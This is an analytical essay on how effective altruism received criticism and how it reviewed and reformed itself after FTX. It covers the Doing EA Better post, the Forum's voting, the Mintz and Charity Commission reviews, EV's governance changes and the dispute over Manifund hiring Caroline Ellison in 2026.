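After the collapse, the same judge listed other signs that had been public. An earlier cryptocurrency donor with ties to EA had pleaded guilty to breaking a US banking law. Bankman-Fried had said he was willing to bet five times as much as the Kelly formula recommends. The formula gives the share of their money a gambler should bet to make it grow fastest in the long run. On an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, that share is 20%, so betting five times as much means staking everything, with a 40% chance of losing it all. The judge concluded that members had identified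 the problem, but that the movement had no good way of acting on criticism.

Criticism of Bankman-Fried was received worse than criticism of models. Before the collapse, a Forum comment gave several well-supported reasons to be wary of him. Readers downvoted it heavily, and the commenter eventually deleted it. The contest could do little about this kind of reaction. Its prizes averaged about $350 per entry, while a researcher who sees a 1% chance of losing a $40,000 grant faces an expected loss of $400. Prizes of that size mostly attract criticism that already feels safe. Some entrants were no doubt sincere, which matters because Charlan Nemeth found that sincere dissent improves a group's thinking more than dissent on request.

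### "Doing EA Better"

Two months after FTX collapsed, a group calling itself ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a long Forum post. *Doing EA Better* argued that EA had become too uniform, hierarchical and closed to outside ideas. It said that EA welcomed "shallow" critiques, which suggest adjustments, but resisted "deep" ones, which challenge its basic beliefs or its distribution of power. It also said that critics had learned to add needless caveats or disguise objections as naive questions. The group believed that many people in EA agreed with them but feared for their careers, access to EA events and chances of funding. The group's members stayed anonymous for the same reasons.

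The post scored 261 points, making it one of the most popular of the month. Such a score would be unlikely if the community buried all deep criticism, but less so if members agreed in private, because votes on the Forum are anonymous and carry no risk for the voter. Interest in the subject probably also raised the score, since almost any member can have an opinion about the community, while far fewer can judge a paper on shrimp welfare.

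ConcernedEAs stayed anonymous and wrote that they would probably continue to do so until "costly signals" showed that deep criticism would not damage anyone's prospects. Costly signals are actions too expensive to fake, such as a large grant to a prominent critic. In a follow-up post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, they said they distrusted funders' assurances because grants seldom went to unorthodox work, grant-makers seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions, and Cremer and Kemp's experience was well known.

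That pattern of grants could have an innocent cause, such as few or poor applications to do unorthodox work. When a researcher at a well-known EA organisation questioned how hostile the movement was, ConcernedEAs replied that he was too well placed within it to judge, and that examples were scarce because fear had stopped people from writing critiques. They may be right, but the shortage of examples can't show that fear caused it.

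The authors were sympathetic to left-wing critics who reject EA altogether, and a commenter on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* thought that they should argue for those critics' conclusions instead of complaining about how members received them. This is fair up to a point, since members can listen politely to an idea and still find it wrong. But an author who expects to be punished for arguing for such conclusions has to deal with that first.

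### Votes, style and standing

In 2025 Bob Jacobs, who used to be closely involved in the movement, argued in *How democratic is effective altruism really* that EA's growing reliance on large donors, its resistance to dissent and the Forum's voting rules all concentrate influence. Popular users' votes count for more, so they can raise their allies' posts and hide their opponents'. Jacobs has also written that when he argued against claims of racial differences in ability, readers went back and downvoted his older posts, which reduced the weight of his future votes.

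Someone in the discussion of Cremer's post had votes worth nine points each, and one participant worked out that only four accounts could have cast them. A single downvote of that size cancels the upvotes of nine new users who each give a comment one point. Weighted voting gives more influence to experienced users, who know the Forum's standards, whereas equal votes would let an outside campaign swamp a discussion. CEA could show how much the weights matter by recalculating old scores with equal votes and publishing how often a hidden comment would have stayed visible. *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list* includes a simpler idea, a setting that would let each reader choose equal weights.

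Votes may also discourage people from writing. A commenter on *Democratising Risk* imagined someone with a draft that has a 90% chance of scoring 4 and a 10% chance of scoring −1. The expected score is 3.5, so the Forum would gain from the post, but the commenter thought that most people would not post it. If only points mattered to them, they would have to mind losing a point more than 36 times as much as they enjoy gaining one. That seems implausible, and their choice makes more sense if they think that a future employer will remember the unpopular opinion.

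The Forum also expects people to write calmly and in detail, with evidence for each claim. In the same discussion, an anonymous critic wrote that EA depended on "wealthy techbros" and that newcomers' reading lists amounted to indoctrination. Readers downvoted the comment, and several explained that it made strong accusations without support and used an insulting word. The moderators warned the critic about other rude comments, but they also suspended a user for two weeks for insulting someone. Jacobs met a milder form of the same reaction when one reader strongly upvoted his essay but thought it sounded like someone getting back at a movement he had left, which makes people defensive. Such standards keep discussion civil, but they favour people who have learned the style and aren't angry.

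Polite critics could also struggle to get attention. Michael Plant, a philosopher whose doctoral supervisors included Peter Singer, argued that charities should measure how happy people say they are, and that this would make mental health a higher priority. He met GiveWell staff about once a year from 2015 and came to feel that they saw him as a crank. By his account, they engaged seriously only after some of GiveWell's donors asked for its opinion. Other EA members took GiveWell's silence as a sign that his ideas were wrong, which is a drawback of the deference that members debate.

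A researcher at Open Philanthropy replied that he had investigated the subject in 2015 and found the evidence weak. He had therefore disagreed with Plant's argument rather than ignored it, but Open Philanthropy had published only some notes from conversations. Plant answered that it would have helped to hear the objections at the time. Without a short published reason, a critic cannot tell whether a funder rejected an argument or never read it.

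### The costs to the people criticised

Critics can also do harm. Torres and others circulated a paragraph from Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, in which he suggested that saving a life in a rich country might do more good than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more. They presented it as support for white supremacy. A defender replied that the paragraph came from a 180-page work for philosophers, and that Beckstead had pledged half his income to charities fighting global poverty. Some members still found the passage deeply objectionable, and they were free to say why. But someone who expects opponents to search an old dissertation for the worst paragraph has a good reason to turn down a prominent job. Such refusals are as hard to detect as criticism that people decide not to write.

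Anonymity protects critics but can harm others. During the argument over Cremer's post, an anonymous account hinted that a pseudonymous commenter might be Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar who had criticised a draft of the paper. He had to interrupt his leave to deny it, and asked the moderators to check the commenter's internet address. Another user, who did not give a full name, told a long story about an imaginary researcher who had no talent for original work and whose boss was afraid to say so, and asked Cremer whether it resembled her case. Another commenter called the story character assassination.

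Readers can check an argument without knowing who made it, but they can't check an anonymous account of someone's experience. If ConcernedEAs say that a critic lost a grant, nobody outside the group can find out whether the application was any good. A trusted third party could help by reading the correspondence and publishing a summary without names.

### Evidence that would settle it

All these critics eventually published, so we can't tell from their cases how many others gave up. One member replied to Cremer that, since the paper was out, nobody had forced her to do anything. Another pointed out that people only hear of suppressed work when the suppression fails.

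The evidence that members fear funders is much stronger than the evidence that funders punish anyone. But fear is enough to keep people quiet, and the funders' public assurances didn't remove it. The cases also suggest that members can safely criticise a model or a policy, and sometimes an organisation, but that doubts about a major donor's character are less welcome. Very few examples support that last point.

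Funders could use their own records to check whether they punished critics. They would list everyone who had published a serious criticism of EA under their own name and later applied for a grant, and match each critic with an applicant who had similar experience in the same field. Outside reviewers would rate the applications without knowing which applicants were the critics. The comparison would show whether critics got less money for applications of similar quality.

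The small number of critics would limit such a study. If 20% of ordinary applicants succeed, the study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that critics succeed half as often, and EA probably doesn't have that many critics who apply for grants. With 50 in each group, it could reliably detect only a drop to a success rate of about 3%, which is close to a blacklist. It would also miss critics who had stopped applying, so funders should count those too.

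A funder could get around the shortage by giving its staff invented applications, identical except that half the applicants had published an attack on the funder, and comparing the scores. The staff would need to agree beforehand to occasional tests of this kind. Finding out who keeps quiet would still require an anonymous survey that includes people who have left.

In December 2021, MacAskill asked critics who wanted funding to write to him, and said he would try to consider their proposals by the end of January. This offer would be the easiest place to start, because listing how many wrote, what they proposed and who got funding would take almost no work.

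## Official reviews and reforms after 2022

Three reviews followed the collapse of FTX, each with better access to internal records than critics of EA's leaders had, more authority, or both. Effective Ventures (EV) hired a law firm to investigate its own dealings with FTX. The Charity Commission examined EV's British charity. Three people inside the movement looked for reforms worth making. None of the reviews examined who had heard the early complaints about Sam Bankman-Fried and what they had done about them, which many members wanted to know.

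| Review | Question | Method | Finding | What the public got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mintz, a law firm, for EV (finished September 2023) | What were EV's dealings with FTX, and did anyone there know of the fraud? | Dozens of interviews, tens of thousands of messages and documents | No evidence that anyone at EV knew | Short statements |
| Charity Commission (opened December 2022, reported 2024) | Were the British charity's trustees protecting its money and running it properly? | Statutory inquiry | No major problems in practice, some weak procedures | A report |
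| Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) | Which reforms would help the movement? | About 20 interviews, two person-months of work | Few clear wins | A summary and a list of ideas |

### What the lawyers and the regulator found

When EV hired Mintz, its leaders did not know whether FTX's bankruptcy estate would sue or what their own files contained. Zachary Robinson, who took over EV's American charity in January 2023, has said EV hired Mintz to prepare for a lawsuit, to show the Charity Commission that it was dealing with problems without waiting for an order, and to learn whether anyone should lose their position over something they had done. Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill, trustees who also had roles at FTX's foundation, took no part in EV's discussions of FTX.

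Mintz found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known of the crime. This finding deserves a good deal of weight, because if several people had known, tens of thousands of messages would probably have contained some trace of it, and prosecutors have charged nobody for their work at EV. But it doesn't rule out that a leader had heard in 2018 that Bankman-Fried lied to colleagues, while knowing nothing about customers' deposits.

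EV published no details. Robinson said this was because people had spoken to the investigators in confidence, and because publication could waive legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's dealings with its lawyers private. The Southern Baptist trustees faced the same choice and waived privilege, which is why outsiders know so much about that case. EV had more to lose at the time, because FTX's estate was trying to recover money from it. In *Habryka's quick takes*, Habryka pointed members to the court filing in which the American charity agreed to pay back $22.5 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was providing the money. EV would say only that it had secured the funds and would not use new donations. After EV settled, the estate's claim was a weaker reason for silence, but the promises of confidentiality to interviewees still applied.

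The Charity Commission announced its inquiry in January 2023. It had no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees but saw possible risks to the charity's assets. Its 2024 report noted that EV had strengthened its finance and legal teams and improved its policies. Robinson stressed that EV had made all these changes before the regulator asked for any. This reflects well on EV, but it also means the regulator was partly assessing fixes EV had already made.

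The Commission has legal powers that a law firm lacks, but they extended only to the British charity, which repaid a little over $4 million of the $26.8 million that EV returned. Most of the FTX money had gone to an American charity that the Commission doesn't regulate. The Commission also asks only whether trustees look after their charity, so it had no reason to examine whether a philosopher should have praised a donor on podcasts.

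### Two person-months of reform

The movement's own review was much smaller. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) brought together people from CEA's Community Health team, a small research institute and Open Philanthropy. Julia Wise interviewed people in six countries, including current and former leaders, board members from inside and outside EA, and specialists in whistleblowing. She also read nearly everything Forum users had written about reform in the previous year. About a dozen other people commented on drafts and ideas.

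The three sent advice on board membership to two large organisations that were already reviewing their boards. They also wrote guidance on conflicts of interest for grant-makers and collected advice from people whose organisations had gone seriously wrong under bad leaders. For most other ideas, some thoughtful people they consulted found the idea promising and others expected it to do harm. The three were more confident that the movement needed a wider range of funders, but they did not know how to bring that about.

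Wise and colleagues also listed work they thought promising but too big for them, including more capacity to investigate suspicious organisations or people, shared risk management, better advice on staffing problems, and a comprehensive investigation of the links between EA and FTX. They admitted that their first name for the project, "EA reform taskforce", had been too grand and might have made people think somebody official was in charge of reform.

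Two person-months is very little work. Even at $15,000 a month, it would have cost $30,000, about 4% of the more than $750,000 that EV spent on legal fees for the Mintz investigation and related matters. The lack of clear wins is therefore weak evidence that good reforms don't exist. A longer project might have tried a few of the disputed ideas on a small scale instead of asking people to predict their results.

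Wise also posted the summary on the EA Forum (Julia, 2023), where a reader asked why the large organisations had not taken on the investigation. Ozzie Gooen replied that, in his personal opinion, nobody was responsible for the task. He said that Open Philanthropy had been a kind of competitor to FTX's foundation, and that CEA had received a lot of FTX's money. He added that funders are usually the most powerful people in the movement and don't enjoy being investigated, and that if Open Philanthropy paid for the work, the investigators might hesitate to publish its mistakes. Gooen also thought that a similar disaster was unlikely to happen soon, so the matter was not urgent. The reader replied that people can put off important work on those grounds until it is too late.

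### The argument over a public post-mortem

In April 2024 Rebecca Kagan explained on the EA Forum why she had resigned from the American board of Effective Ventures the year before. She had disagreed seriously with the board and with EA's leaders about their conduct before and after FTX collapsed. She wanted an outside investigation of the movement's mistakes over FTX, with public results.

Several members supported her. One could not understand why a movement that put hundreds of hours into criticism contests would not pay one investigator to study its worst disaster. Another asked whether any leader had argued that Bankman-Fried might well be dishonest but was worth backing for the money. The member wrote that this would be a bad sign, though it would not necessarily disqualify a person forever. A commenter on the reform project had heard from someone close to events that influential people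 had seen enough to raise a concern and had never been held accountable.

Some opponents thought an investigation would study the wrong thing. One compared the movement to a bank whose main protection against fraud was that its executives might hear rumours, and argued that finding out how well the rumours had travelled would not fix such a bank. In this opponent's view, the movement lacked people who knew how to manage the risk of fraud, and the usual methods assume a manager with formal authority, which nobody in EA has. A supporter argued from the same premise that an investigation was needed, because leaders would keep relying on rumour until somebody showed in detail why it had failed, and no one would feel responsible if it failed again. Someone else objected to the word "rumour", because former colleagues had described dishonesty they had seen themselves.

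Robinson, who had become CEA's chief executive six weeks before Kagan's post, gave his full answer later in the year. He thought people wanted an investigation for two different reasons. Some wanted to restore trust by finding out who knew what and when. Others wanted to improve the system, as aviation investigators do when they set blame aside so that pilots will admit their mistakes. He doubted that either kind would work, for these reasons:

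- Journalists, lawyers and the trial had already made a great deal public, and some people who asked for an investigation had not realised how much.
- Those with private information had little reason to cooperate, since they risked lawsuits and public criticism.
- An investigator would have to promise anonymity and leave out details, and the result would then convince few sceptics.
- Sceptics would not believe an insider, and an outsider might not understand the community.
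- The Mintz work had already been expensive, and CEA had better uses for the money.

His point about access is serious, because the Southern Baptist inquiry got its documents only after delegates to an annual meeting had voted for it, and EA has no annual meeting that can order anything. The argument from cost is weaker, because EV spent its money largely on protecting itself in a legal dispute, and the result answered the question that members disputed least.

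A much cheaper inquiry could have avoided most of these problems. An investigator could have asked each leader whom *TIME* reported as having heard the complaints what they heard, when, from whom, and whom they told, then published the answers and any refusals. This would have required no privileged documents, and members could have learned something even from a refusal. MacAskill had by then published his own recollections, which shows that a leader could do so. But one person's account, written without questions from anyone else, is less useful than several accounts that readers can compare.

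Robinson conceded that nobody had clearly been responsible for explaining the failures. New chief executives might have done it, but they were too busy with the crisis. EV also restricted what staff could say. At first a central office had to approve every public statement about FTX. From February 2023 staff still needed approval, but only for comments on EV's relationship with FTX or its legal structure, the subjects members most wanted to hear about. No investigation of the kind Kagan wanted appears to have been published since.

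### What Effective Ventures changed

EV did more to fix its own organisation than to explain what had happened. Most of its reforms address failures that someone could have noticed without knowing anything about the fraud.

| Failure | Reform | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteer boards made the executive decisions for about a dozen projects | Each charity appointed a chief executive | Robinson also ran CEA, because EV could not find a suitable replacement |
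| Two trustees held posts at a major donor's foundation | Entirely new boards, and formal declarations of conflicts of interest | Boards of only three and four people, so one absence matters |
| Some projects spent money that FTX had promised but not sent | Spending rules, minimum reserves, more experienced finance staff | Some of the auditors' recommendations were still unfinished in 2024 |
| It was unclear how much research anyone did on donors | Background checks on donors of more than $50,000 | The checks depend mostly on existing records |
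| Staff might be afraid to report wrongdoing | A simpler policy with better protection for whistleblowers | A written policy cannot make staff trust it |
| Complaints about a trustee did not reach the board | More people to complain to, rules for passing complaints on, easier anonymous reports | CEA, then still part of EV, mishandled a harassment case from 2024 |
| Trouble in one project endangered all the others | Closure, with each project becoming independent | Each project has to build its own safeguards |

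The third failure was the most basic. Projects that spent FTX money before it arrived were in practice spending general funds that EV had not assigned to any of them. Robinson called this embarrassing, and a competent finance department at any charity would have stopped it.

All of EV's trustees at the time of the collapse had left by 2024, for various reasons. Some were burnt out, some could contribute little because they had to stay out of FTX matters, one resigned over misconduct, and others disagreed with the board or with EA's leaders. EV also changed how it chose their successors. It had favoured people who knew EA and had a background in fields like philosophy, but now gave more weight to experience of running organisations. Candidates had to declare their conflicts of interest and list possible controversies about themselves. EV consulted the Community Health team, contacted former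 colleagues whom the candidate had not suggested, and let project leaders object. These checks might have helped in 2018, when people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had information about him but did not know how to pass it on.

Robinson found it hard to recruit for these posts. The boards met for an hour twice a week for many months, British law makes it very difficult to pay trustees, and board members could expect public criticism that they couldn't answer because of confidentiality. He wanted the movement to celebrate people who accept such roles. That is reasonable, because a movement that only punishes its leaders will have fewer to choose from. But trustees are also more likely to ask hard questions if they expect them from the movement's members.

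### Whether the donor checks would have caught FTX

EV now checks the background of everyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000, a threshold that was less than 0.1% of its income in 2023. It also keeps a list of people whose money it will refuse, and now gives more weight to doubts about a donor's character. At least one project decided not to approach someone because of this process. But Robinson thought the checks would probably not have uncovered the fraud at FTX, and that uncovering it would have taken at least an expert audit.

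The reason is that EV's screening service relies mainly on legal cases and reports of past misconduct, and Bankman-Fried had no criminal record. Suppose that 5% of large donors in a risky industry are frauds. In the survey of workplace fraud by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 88% of offenders had passed a background check, so suppose that 88% of fraudulent donors would pass too, along with every honest one. The chance that a donor who passes is a fraud is then:

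(0.05 × 0.88) ÷ (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95) = 4.4%

A clean result lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.4%, so the check may do more harm than good if it makes a charity less cautious about a donor.

The attention to character is a bigger change than the screening software, because the former Alameda staff had complained about character. It could have mattered only if someone had told EV about those complaints. A member who took part in the argument over Kagan's post suggested the more direct step of asking for independent assurance about the source of any very large gift. The member thought a competent forensic accountant would have noticed within days that FTX mixed customers' money with its own. A charity could also have read the published audit reports for free. They included nothing on FTX's internal controls, which was a warning sign.

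EV's last reform was to close, and CEA was the final project to leave. In a reply quoted in *All of Austin's Comments + Replies*, Oscar Howie of CEA explained why it still needed a new structure when no other projects were left. For example, EV's two charities required two chief executives, while an independent CEA would need one. Closure stops one project's bad donor from harming the others, but it also divides the safeguards among separate organisations. EV's list of unwelcome donors covered about a dozen projects. Robinson expected independent organisations to make their own decisions about donors, so one may accept money that another has refused.

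### Manifund hires Caroline Ellison

Manifund, the fundraising platform, never belonged to EV, so none of EV's reforms applied to it. In September 2026 it revealed that it had employed Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research, for two months. She had received a two-year sentence for her part in the FTX fraud. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reports that she left prison in January.

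- 13 July 2026: Ellison began a work trial at Manifund under the pseudonym "Carol".
- 10 August: She became a full-time employee. Nine days later the cryptocurrency news site Protos reported that she and the FTX co-founder Gary Wang had received five-year trading bans.
- 11 September: Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, announced who Carol was.
- 12 September: Chen wrote on X that it "might be lights out for Manifund".

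*Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) gives the reasons for the hire. Chen had enjoyed Ellison's blog and invited her to a festival, where she asked about a job. He felt indebted to the FTX Future Fund, which had helped pay for the company that Manifund grew out of, though he had also lost money as an FTX customer. He believed in redemption and thought she had admitted her faults and served her sentence. He also needed skilled staff, and Ellison had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions worth five or six figures. She wrote that she was deeply sorry and understood why some people would not want to work with her.

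Chen apologised for the "minor deception" of the pseudonym but defended it, saying that people often work with a famous person under another name. Ellison said she had not wanted a public announcement when she might lose the job a month later. That explains the pseudonym during the four-week trial, but not during the following month, when she had a permanent job and was still dealing with Manifund's users as Carol. Donors use Manifund to pass money to other people, and they could not decide whether her record mattered to them because they did not know who she was.

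Members objected at once, many under their own names. Cate Hall called the hire "truly terrible judgment" and expected it to damage other EA organisations as well as Manifund. A reader called Electrace argued that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and that finding bad transactions was the minimum to expect of anyone in the job. Electrace also asked whether Manifund had advertised the post or considered anyone else. Chen later clarified that his sense of debt explained why he would consider someone others would reject outright, but that he decided to hire her because of an interview, the trial and a shortage of staff.

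CEA's response had the most practical effect. It would stop giving Manifund a platform, including recruiting booths at its events, for the foreseeable future. Robinson wrote that he believed in second chances and had once managed a grant programme on criminal justice reform, but he thought that someone recently convicted of financial crimes had not earned a role with influence over money and philanthropy. He added that such a conviction would bar a person from a finance job at CEA, regardless of the effect on its reputation.

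Toon (2026), in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, called this a ban by CEA, but Robinson had not said that Manifund's staff could not attend. Chen, who writes on the Forum as Austin, called CEA's action "entirely reasonable", apologised for making its work harder and said he hoped to regain its trust. He also said that Manifund had only two full-time staff and moved about $10 million a year, and that he had not expected anyone to see its hiring as a decision by the whole movement.

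### The lawsuit and the outcome

The hire drew attention to an older problem with a Future Fund grant. In 2022 the fund gave $500,000 for a programme in which successful users of Manifold, a prediction website, chose charities to receive donations. FTX's estate sued Manifold for $508,000 in 2024 and added Manifund's charity to the case in July 2025. Piancey reports that the estate now demands at least $1,508,000.

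According to Chen, the programme had already given most of the money away. GiveWell received about $61,000, Rethink Priorities about $27,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which now belongs to CEA, about $38,000. Manifund had offered to return what was left. Chen compared this with Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum and returned about $1.7 million, or 40%, of the roughly $4.2 million it received from the Future Fund. EV had returned everything.

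Some members thought that Manifund should repay the full $500,000 even if the estate would settle for less, and that doing so would make it easier to accept Ellison. Austin found the idea of full repayment unintuitive but was considering a large personal donation to help resolve the case. He worried that most people would still avoid Manifund after full repayment, and set up a poll to find out. Manifund held between $6 million and $8 million, but nearly all of it belonged to its donors or to particular projects. It had about $400,000 it could freely spend, enough for three to six months, and the estate was demanding almost four times that amount.

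Neither Manifund nor Ellison appears to have announced her departure, and the lawsuit does not seem to have ended. Manifund had not closed by late November. Chen had invited people to an event on 20 and 21 November at Mox, its venue in San Francisco, and two days later Jacobin was still describing Ellison as a recent hire who had caused an uproar. *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?* (Derschowitz, 2026) also covered her, because Julia Garner plays her in *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX. After more than two months, Manifund had lost its place at CEA's events and some goodwill because of the objections, but it apparently hadn't changed its decision to hire her.

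### Stronger norms or a defence of reputation

The reaction looks like progress compared with 2018. People then took their complaints about Bankman-Fried to leaders in private, and few members heard about them for years. In 2026 the objections were public within hours, and the head of CEA stated a general principle about who should handle donors' money. He also concluded that the movement had given its trust "too easily and too fast", which fairly describes how it had treated Bankman-Fried.

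The comparison makes the movement look better than it should, though, because objecting to Ellison carried little risk. She had no money to give, she had admitted her crimes in court, and hardly anyone's job depended on Manifund. In 2021, Bankman-Fried was rich, admired and about to fund a large part of the movement. Ellison had also visibly damaged a close-knit group, and the black sheep effect seems most likely to appear in such cases. The reaction may therefore show only that effective altruists will condemn a disgraced colleague, which there was little reason to doubt.

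Even the critics had mixed motives. Hall was worried about harm to other organisations' reputations. Robinson insisted that he disliked the decision itself as well as its effect on CEA's work, and his rule about finance jobs supports this claim, because it would apply even if no journalist noticed. But he wrote in the month when the US government was turning "effective altruism" into an insult, and any chief executive in his position would have wanted some distance from Ellison. Following a norm and protecting a reputation would have led to the same action, so this case can't show how much each mattered.

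A case in which publicity would have hurt CEA would be more informative, and CEA had already had one in the harassing document about its own employee. The two cases are different in kind, but CEA acted far faster on somebody else's mistake than on its own. Members will be able to tell that norms have become stronger when leaders ask awkward questions about a generous and popular donor whom nobody has yet accused of a crime.

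Courts punished Ellison, and her sentence was short partly because she helped to convict Bankman-Fried. The critics' position also has a drawback, since a movement that won't employ people who confess may discourage others from coming forward. Robinson's rule is narrower than a general exclusion. He objected to a job in finance or philanthropy so soon after prison and hoped that she would find other good uses for her skills. But he did not say how long she should wait or what would count as earning trust back, and without such criteria a temporary exclusion can easily become permanent.

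### What nobody could veto

Robinson also reminded readers that "nobody runs EA, including CEA". CEA could refuse Manifund a booth but could not stop it from hiring Ellison. Neither could Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, because it had never given Manifund a grant. Manifund's income came mainly from a 5% fee for matching donors with projects. Critics of the movement often want its organisations to depend less on one funder, and Manifund is a small example of an organisation with that independence. The same independence that let it hire Ellison regardless of the funder's opinion would also have let it publish an attack on the funder.

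A movement like this should expect decisions that most of its members oppose. Suppose that 50 organisations could each make a hire of this kind, and that each has only a 2% chance of deciding that it is a good idea. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When anyone in a group can act alone, the one who acts is usually the most optimistic, and the others share the consequences. This happened in 2022, when MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk. Bostrom and his colleagues suggested that people in this position give weight to the fact that others who could have acted chose not to.

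That argument may not easily persuade Chen. One critic compared the hire with his earlier decision to invite Richard Hanania to the festival where Chen later met Ellison. Hanania is a political writer who has disowned racist articles he once wrote under a pseudonym. Chen replied that he felt somewhat vindicated, because Hanania had since supported several EA causes. If Chen believes his critics were wrong about Hanania, he has a reason to discount their disapproval next time. He may be right about a particular person, but the organisations that share the risk have no say in his decision.

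Giving somebody a veto would solve this but create a worse problem. A body that could stop Manifund from hiring Ellison could also stop an institute from hiring a critic, and Carla Zoe Cremer's experience suggests that some researchers would expect it to. It would also have to rule on its own members' conduct. CEA can currently withdraw its platform from small organisations, which have no similar power over CEA.

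A milder remedy would be for CEA to publish in advance what it expects of any organisation that recruits at its events. For example, it could require an organisation that handles other people's money to tell donors if a member of its finance staff has a recent fraud conviction. Manifund would then have known the consequences of secrecy before July, and Ellison could have applied for a job under a rule written before her name came up. An outside panel could apply the same conditions to CEA's own staff. Donors can already ask a platform who handles their money before they send it.
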